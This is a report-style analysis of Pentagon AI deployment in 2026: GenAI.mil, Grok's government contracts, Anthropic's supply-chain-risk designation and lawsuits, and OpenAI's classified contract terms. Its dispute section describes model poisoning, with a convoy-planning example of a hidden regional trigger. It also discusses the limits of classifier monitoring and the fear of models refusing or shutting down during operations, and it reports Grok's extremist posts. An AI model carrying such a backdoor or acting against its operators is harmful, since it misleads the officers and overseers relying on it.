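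James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, gave a more believable estimate in September. He said about half a million of the 1.7 million people who had used the site seemed to use AI nearly every day (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). That is about one in six of the people with access, still a lot for a product less than a year old. Mazol said only about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration began.

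The same week, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said the site had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is more than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the site, so the two figures can't both be up-to-date counts of people. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since it was the same as in July, before ChatGPT and Grok attracted new users. But then almost everyone who had ever tried the site would have had to use it that week. The weekly figure may count visits, or count a person once for each model they used.

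None of these numbers measures whether people did better or faster work, and some people used the site because their bosses told them to. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said their team members could not bring them work without running it through AI at least once. The official had a reasonable aim, to force people to learn, but the rule also produces prompts from people who didn't need help.

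#### Twenty minutes at home

Another official, also speaking anonymously, told Vincent that the department should not "oversell" its progress. This official paid for Claude at home and could do as much with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API (application programming interface), so other software could not send requests to its models. The official also could not build agents or use the site from inside an email inbox.

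If the official had to collect figures from 30 emails in a spreadsheet, a program with API and inbox access could send each message to the model and fill in the table. On GenAI.mil, the official would have to copy text into the chat window and copy the results back out. Most of the lost time would come from the missing connections, even if the model were just as good.

The complaint about agents seems to contradict the Pentagon's account. In April, DefenseScoop (2026) covered staff building agents on the site, and officials put the number at 100,000. In June, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office claimed "hundreds of thousands". A Navy photo from July shows members of its task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

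Both sides may be right, because people use the word "agent" for different things. Many of the agents on GenAI.mil could be saved instructions, such as to always write in the format of an Army memo. The official probably meant a program that can work through a task across several systems, which needs access that GenAI.mil lacked. This official also may not have had the feature.

The 20-minute comparison is one person's estimate, and the official may have picked a task that suits Claude well. A home computer also has fewer security controls, for good reason. But the complaint is more useful than another user count because it identifies specific missing features.

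Adding agents would be expensive because an agent can call a model dozens of times to finish one task. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said at a conference in September that the department was already short of computing power, and he wanted staff to use models no larger than a task needs. At the same conference, Mazol promised to extend frontier models to the secret and top secret networks, where every extra chip has to go into an accredited facility.

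### Grok for Government

xAI announced Grok for Government on July 14, 2025, the day it received its $200 million Pentagon award. It offered its existing products to federal, state and local agencies, and promised custom models for national security and science. It also promised to make models available in classified environments, with help from engineers who had security clearances, as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported. GSA had added xAI to its schedule, the catalog from which any federal agency can buy.

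The previous week, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologized two days before it announced the government product. It said the underlying model was not the cause, and that a change to the code around its X bot had made Grok prone to echoing users' extremist posts for 16 hours.

WIRED reported in August that GSA had been close to a deal with xAI and dropped it after the posts. The magazine later reported that the White House had told GSA to make Grok available again as soon as possible. GSA announced the 42-cent offer in September.

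That month Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth to question the Pentagon award. She cited Grok's antisemitic posts and its record of spreading misinformation. She also worried that Musk could benefit improperly from access to government data. Before xAI won the award, Musk had spent months in the administration cutting other companies' contracts through the Department of Government Efficiency.

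In brief public replies to Mathews in July, the Pentagon said it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies, and GSA said it welcomed all American companies and models that followed its terms. xAI did not respond to her. Katie Miller, a former Trump administration official who had gone to work for xAI, promoted Grok as the "only truth-seeking AI available to the US Government."

None of these comments dealt with the posts. xAI's own explanation best answers that objection, because a version of Grok on a government network would have different instructions and would not need to read posts on X, so the same failure would be unlikely. But xAI, which wrote the faulty code for X and released it to the public without catching the problem, would also write the instructions for the government version. An agency could reduce the risk by testing each new version before using it. Grok's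 failure was easy to notice, but a subtler bias in summaries of news or intelligence could go unnoticed for a long time.

The objection about Musk's influence is harder to judge. Favoritism doesn't explain the timing very well, because the award came a month after President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. But those companies had won more than $38 billion in government contracts over the years, and Musk still had allies in the administration. If WIRED's account is right, the White House intervened for xAI at GSA.

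### Joining SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX launches spy satellites and other secret payloads for the military and sells a satellite service called Starshield to government customers. It therefore already had facility clearances, cleared employees and secure buildings, which would take a young AI company years to acquire.

SpaceX's clearance doesn't automatically extend to xAI. The government assesses each legal entity, so xAI needs its own clearance to hold classified information as long as it remains a separate subsidiary. But SpaceX, which already knows the process well, could sponsor xAI for a clearance if it needed the company for classified work.

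SpaceX could also sign a classified contract itself and have its own cleared employees install and run Grok. It would then do for xAI roughly what Palantir did for Anthropic, except that SpaceX and xAI would share an owner and the profits. Vincent calls the maker of the Grok version on GenAI.mil "Starshield AI", which suggests that SpaceX's government business now sells the model.

The merger may have complicated the government's checks for foreign influence. xAI's Qatari and Saudi investors, among others, became shareholders in SpaceX. They own a smaller share of the much larger company, so they probably have less influence over Grok than before. But the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency now has to consider them when it reviews SpaceX, which launches the country's spy satellites.

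The merger's benefit to xAI is easy to overstate. The company had won its Pentagon award and promised cleared engineers seven months earlier. Grok also needed its own approval to join GenAI.mil. SpaceX's clearances would not have helped much there, because the site handles only unclassified data, and ChatGPT joined the same day without a comparable parent company. The merger should matter much more on classified networks, for which xAI agreed to new terms with the Pentagon in 2026.

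By September 2026, military staff were using Grok in the Maven Smart System. Michael, defending the Pentagon's decision to replace Claude, said they had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT and Claude, but he gave no figures. Speed is useful to an officer who needs a summary during an attack, but smaller models also tend to be faster, and Michael didn't say whether Grok's answers were as accurate.

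## Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems in 2026

The Pentagon replaced Claude after failing to agree with Anthropic on who should set limits on the model's military use. The dispute began over a single contract term. By March 9, 2026, Anthropic had sued the Pentagon in two federal courts, which later reached opposite results under different laws.

### The "any lawful use" term

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. This term lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's usage policy prohibits. Hegseth put the requirement under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

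Anthropic and the Pentagon had been discussing such a term since the fall. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon. They could not agree on the two restrictions Anthropic wanted to keep, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can legally buy some commercial phone-location data. No team of analysts could read all of it, but a model could use it to profile everyone in a city. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. Amodei wrote in a January 15 email that the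 limits came from knowing how these models fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, telling the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and its founding purpose. A more reliable model might therefore settle the argument about autonomous weapons but not the one about surveillance.

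The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. His alarm is understandable, since a crew defending a ship against drones might have less than a minute to act.

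Hegseth also wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." On this view, Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and the use of force, and a company should not add its own limits.

Rita Lin, the judge in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy. She noted that the remark about phone calls concerned an offer to allow exceptions. Both sides may have described the same offer accurately. Anthropic could see a phone call as flexibility, while the Pentagon saw a company that could obstruct an officer's use of a weapon.

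The disagreement matters more than the Pentagon's assurance about its intentions suggests, because current officials cannot promise what their successors will want. A contract would have bound both groups.

#### The Venezuela operation

In another Pentagon complaint, Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

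Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in that operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Even so, an officer who hears that a supplier is asking about a secret raid has some reason to wonder what it would do if it disliked the answer.

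### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on February 24. According to Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

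Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. The designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, and it lets an agency exclude those products. He also threatened to keep Anthropic from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The law dates from the Korean War and lets the president make companies accept and prioritize orders for national defense. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the act lets the government dictate how it may use a company's model.

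Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. The Pentagon could answer that depending on a supplier it distrusts is dangerous because the product is essential. But forcing Anthropic to cooperate would have left the military relying on an unwilling company for new models, which the Pentagon later said it feared.

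On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying Anthropic could not do so "in good conscience." He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

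Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have forced Amazon to choose between its military customers and Anthropic, in which it is a major investor. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to issue such a broad order.

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. In his account, the dispute began as a manageable negotiation, but the risk grew as it went on. He wrote that Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for a say in operations and used the talks for publicity, becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. During active military operations, he said, its leaders also questioned a use of Claude that their existing terms clearly allowed. Michael concluded that the Pentagon would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

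Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. That same morning, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. Lin dates the order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals court's opinion gives March 6.

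### Could Anthropic alter Claude on a classified network?

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic responded with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They said the company cannot see or control a deployed model, and that the model does not drift because its weights stay the same until someone installs a replacement. The government offered no evidence against any of these claims.

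The Pentagon's argument changed as the case went on. In a declaration on March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Lin that Anthropic's access to a running model was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic might deliberately train a flaw into a later version before delivering it.

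Such a flaw is technically possible. For example, a company could train a model to plan supply convoys well but leave out the fuel whenever the plan mentioned a certain region. A tester who never asked about that region would see nothing wrong. Inspecting the model's weights can't rule out such a flaw either, because researchers still only partly understand what the weights do.

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version and can keep the old one if they distrust the new one. Michael said the Pentagon was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, but the government did not claim to have found any.

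The Pentagon also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. OpenAI, Google or xAI could poison a model just as Anthropic could. The Pentagon therefore had no technical reason to exclude Anthropic and keep the others, so its case depended on whether Anthropic was less trustworthy.

The evidence that Anthropic would commit sabotage is weak. Anthropic announced its objections and offered to help the Pentagon leave, which a company planning secret sabotage would not normally do.

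The Pentagon had a better argument that did not require a secret plot. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some requests, and it could train the next version to refuse more. An officer might discover a new refusal only when the request mattered. Testing should catch many of these refusals, since testers can try the requests they expect officers to make, but it can't cover every situation that might come up in a war.

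### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. According to the law firm Jones Walker, this split the litigation between two courts. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic could challenge the other designation, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth, in an ordinary trial court in California.

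| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Scope | The Pentagon's national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
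| Result | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Upheld 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |

### The California ruling

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers lawfully. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Amodei had publicly criticized the government's position, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance", "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a high security clearance. Officials raised a supply chain concern only after the dispute had reached the press.

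The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. It also pointed out that Michael had kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements, which would be odd if the Pentagon wanted to punish Amodei for them. But Lin reasoned from the same negotiations that Michael would not have been close to signing a new contract with Anthropic if he really believed it might sabotage military systems.

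She found another weakness in the government's reply. Its lawyers had argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a later version of Claude whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed danger.

The designation also failed under § 3252. Lin read the law as covering hidden attacks, such as malicious code, by hostile parties, not a supplier's open position in a negotiation. The law also required Hegseth to explain why milder measures would fail, and he had not done so. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting before the company could see and answer the accusations.

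Anthropic won only part of its case. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. Lin also ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on one claim because the record did not show that they had made final decisions to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

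On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during "an active military conflict".

At the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might remain unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026). On June 3, Hegseth denied Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation.

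#### The majority

Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Rao joined it. They relied on the broad wording of the 2018 law, which they read to mean that a supplier can create a supply chain risk by manipulating a product's design or operation so that it denies the government some function. They accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

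This reading also let them set aside Anthropic's evidence that it had no kill switch. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude in training, and the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber." The Pentagon could refuse an update it distrusted, but its model would then fall behind its adversaries' models. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas described a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

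Anthropic argued that Hegseth should have considered milder measures. The majority thought he could reasonably choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every way each major contractor might use Claude.

Anthropic also objected that the Pentagon had skipped the advance notice the law normally requires. The majority said any mistake was harmless because Anthropic saw the Pentagon's reasons on March 19, responded to them and still failed to change Hegseth's mind. It also held that, given the need to act quickly, the Pentagon's procedure satisfied due process.

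The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

#### The dissent

Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. The word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and judges often interpret a listed word by looking at its neighbors. She concluded that "manipulate" refers to deliberate acts of subversion and deception. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked.

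She also considered what the ruling would mean for Anthropic's replacement, which would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

Her objection is strong because the majority's reading seems to cover a lot of ordinary business. A radio maker that openly locks its radios to certain frequencies has also designed a product to deny some functions. All the frontier AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, such companies' main protection is the secretary's judgment about which restrictions are dangerous.

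On the stakes, the majority reasonably replies that an officer can plan around a radio's limits because they are in the manual, while nobody can list in advance everything a language model will refuse. But that is true of all such models, including those the Pentagon chose instead.

#### How the rulings fit together

The two courts' readings of the laws are compatible. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252, according to Bot Mutiny. The courts disagree more directly about the Constitution, especially about why the Pentagon acted.

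Each court has evidence on its side. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24 as the penalty for refusing the contract term, which suggests he would not have imposed it if Anthropic had agreed. This supports the D.C. Circuit. But the refusal doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying it for unrelated work. Anger at Anthropic's public criticism better explains the scale of the response. Lin reviewed those wider orders, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

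The judges did not divide neatly by party. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao and that President Biden appointed Lin. But President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented.

### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) summarizes its arguments. Anthropic says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It argues that the Pentagon justified skipping advance notice with one sentence about urgency, and that this gave an American company less protection than courts have given alleged foreign terrorist groups. It also says the majority ignored what Hegseth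 said about the company's "ideology".

As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three is a small number of cases to base a forecast on, and full appeals courts deny most rehearing requests. The government has also appealed Lin's March injunction to another appeals court, and both sides agreed to pause that case until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

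For now, the § 4713 designation stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own information systems and those its contractors run for it. Lin's ruling protects contractors that use Claude for unrelated business, but some may drop it anyway to avoid trouble. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

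Anthropic told Lin that if the full set of bans took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about the bans. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue was still growing that spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already limiting the damage.

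### Moving the Pentagon off Claude

Claude remained on classified networks for months after the ban. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. The United States was at war with Iran that spring, and US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, whose language features ran on Claude. An Arms Control Association article on AI's major role in the war discussed Claude's place in Maven. Military staff therefore very likely used Claude in the war after the president banned it, but the court rulings do not show what they used it for.

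Anthropic argued that it made no sense for the Pentagon to demand six more months of Claude while forbidding contractors to use it. The demand is consistent with the Pentagon's later argument that the danger came from new versions of Claude, not the one it had already tested, but it is much harder to reconcile with Michael's original warning that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a battle.

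Palantir and military staff had built prompts and workflows around Claude, so the Pentagon had to do more than install another model. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. He said the work in Maven and on Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago".

The 180-day deadline had passed more than a week earlier. Michael did not explain what the 90% was a share of. It could be systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10% may well have included the most difficult ones. The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed that it finished by the end of September.

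Still, if Michael was right about Maven, Palantir replaced Claude in its best-known military system in less than six months, during a war. This suggests a determined customer can change models fairly quickly, at least when it has several willing suppliers. The cost of the change is not public, and neither is whether it made anyone's work worse for a time. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, but he had an incentive to present the change as a success.

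Michael also wanted several suppliers for a reason independent of the dispute. He said that if Google had been the only one and Gemini had fallen behind its competitors, the military would have been stuck with a worse product.

### Claude in the rest of the government

Soon after Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Treasury, the State Department and the government's personnel office moved to cut off access. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders.

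Lin's injunction reversed much of this. In early April, the administration told the court that it had removed the "stigmatizing labels" from Anthropic and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

The government was also interested in Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced on April 7 for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials ten days later. Around the same time, news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it.

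The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly starting to use an Anthropic model within about six weeks of Hegseth's designation. A saboteur could do great harm with either a tool that looks for software flaws or one that helps plan military operations. If the Pentagon distinguishes between the two, the government gave Lin no evidence to explain why.

Lin's August ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban, so civilian agencies may use Claude. They may also choose a competitor for ordinary reasons, such as price or quality. There is no public count of how many have returned to Claude. Anthropic's $1 offer expired before the ruling.

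## The 2026 agreements for classified networks

In 2026 the Pentagon required AI companies to accept its "any lawful use" term before their models could move onto classified networks. Anthropic refused. xAI, OpenAI and Google agreed between February and April, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced a group of eight suppliers.

### xAI signs first

A defense official confirmed xAI's agreement on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI let the military use Grok in classified systems and accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Neither side has published the wording, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI kept any limits.

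xAI had already shown more interest in weapons work than its rivals. It bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported. OpenAI also took part, but only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets.

The deal gave the Pentagon a possible replacement for Claude and a precedent to show the other companies. But officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult, and it wasn't clear that Grok could do everything Claude did. So the Pentagon also sped up its talks with Google and OpenAI.

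### OpenAI's three limits

On February 23, a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close" to a deal. They signed one four days later, the same day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

OpenAI explained the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said that the military needed strong AI models and that OpenAI also wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

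OpenAI announced three "red lines" that bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The first two closely resemble the limits Anthropic had refused to drop.

The contract wording OpenAI published contains several exceptions that are absent from the announced limits. The last row of the table comes from an addition OpenAI announced on March 2.

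| Subject | Published wording | What it forbids that the law allows |
|---|---|---|
| General use | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols | Probably nothing |
| Autonomous weapons | No directing them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | Nothing beyond existing law and policy |
| High-stakes decisions | None that need a human's approval under the same rules | Nothing beyond existing law and policy |
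| Intelligence work | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Little or nothing |
| Domestic surveillance (March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data | Deliberate monitoring with data that agencies may legally buy |

No law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026) points out in a letter to Hegseth, so the weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon decides which levels are appropriate, so the clause does not automatically rule out a weapon that picks its own targets.

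The clause still has some value. The Pentagon can normally deal privately with an officer's breach of internal policy, but once the policy is part of a contract, the breach also gives OpenAI a reason to end the agreement.

The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, however. OpenAI says this would not matter, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the date of Directive 3000.09, January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, and a government lawyer could argue that this means whatever policy is in force at the time. An unpublished clause may settle the question.

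The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness. Suppose the Pentagon wanted a model to decide which employees to investigate as possible leakers. Many people would consider those decisions high-stakes, but the published wording would not prevent this use unless a rule required a person to approve each choice.

#### The surveillance wording of March

The original surveillance clause did little to address Anthropic's concern about AI analysis of purchased data about Americans. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that the law did not restrict this practice.

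The agreement led some OpenAI employees to object, customers to boycott ChatGPT and at least one senior employee to resign, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Altman apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and went back to the Pentagon to change it.

Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence applies this ban to deliberate tracking or monitoring that uses commercially acquired personal information. This is the only published clause that clearly forbids something the law allows. An analyst who bought phone-location records and asked the model to trace one American's movements would break the contract, even if the purchase was legal.

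But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap. An agency that collects a foreign suspect's messages will also collect messages from Americans who wrote to that person. If a model searches the whole collection, it will process the Americans' messages too, and the Pentagon could say it was not deliberately monitoring them. "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so the clause probably does not protect a foreign student or tourist in the United States. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers might argue narrows the ban.

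OpenAI said the Pentagon had also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. Altman wrote that their use would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The exclusion applies to certain organizations rather than to all intelligence work, and the contract has a clause on intelligence activities. An intelligence officer at US Central Command, which is a military command, could presumably use the model.

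On March 3, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new surveillance wording but had not formally signed it. They probably signed it later, since an OpenAI spokesperson said in September that the signed agreement contained its limits. But neither side appears to have published the signed March text.

### How OpenAI says it enforces the limits

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It was referring to Anthropic's 2025 contract, which *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator thezvi, distinguishes from the revised contract that Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on. The 2025 contract had stricter written terms than OpenAI's, since it barred mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare even where the law allowed them, but Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon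 complied. OpenAI accepted weaker promises and says it has better means of checking them.

One of these is where the model runs. OpenAI supplies it only through the cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as the one inside a drone. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

Keeping the model in the cloud makes it hard to use in a single drone in combat, which may lose its connection and has to react at once. A researcher at Google DeepMind, speaking anonymously, told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone. But a model in a data center could still choose targets for a group of drones and send them instructions before they take off. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to rely on its contract and its other safeguards.

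OpenAI also says it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the software around the model that checks requests and answers. This includes classifiers that look for requests that might cross one of its limits. OpenAI promised not to supply models without safety training or with their "guardrails off". Fortune noted in early March that OpenAI still planned to build some of these technical systems.

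A classifier on a classified network can flag a request, but it may lack the context needed to judge it. An analyst's request for the model to match 5,000 phone numbers with names and addresses looks much the same whether the numbers belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans at a protest, so someone has to find out where the list came from.

OpenAI's answer is to have employees with security clearances "in the loop". Some are engineers who help the government use the model, and others are safety researchers. The company has not said how many there are, how much of the Pentagon's activity they can see, or whether they can stop a use they object to.

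Under the contract that The Intercept obtained, dated February 27, OpenAI may deploy the engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. These are the headquarters that run American military operations, each responsible for a region, such as the Middle East, or a type of operation, such as cyberwarfare. The engineers will help government employees set up and use the system. They would therefore be both the military's technical support and part of OpenAI's check on it. An engineer who depends on a command for access and cooperation may find it hard to report that command for misuse.

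Cleared engineers may also find it hard to report problems to the company. In letters dated March 25, six Democratic senators asked OpenAI and other suppliers whether these engineers had a way to warn company leaders who lacked clearances (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). An engineer who saw the model being misused in a secret operation could not legally describe that operation to an uncleared executive. OpenAI could largely solve this by getting clearances for a few executives and lawyers, but they would also need the government's permission to learn about the specific operation.

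The contract's "System Oversight" section might answer some of these questions, but the Pentagon blacked out all of it. The title could refer to OpenAI's right to monitor the system, the Pentagon's supervision of it, or both.

The papers that The Intercept received about Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because in September The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

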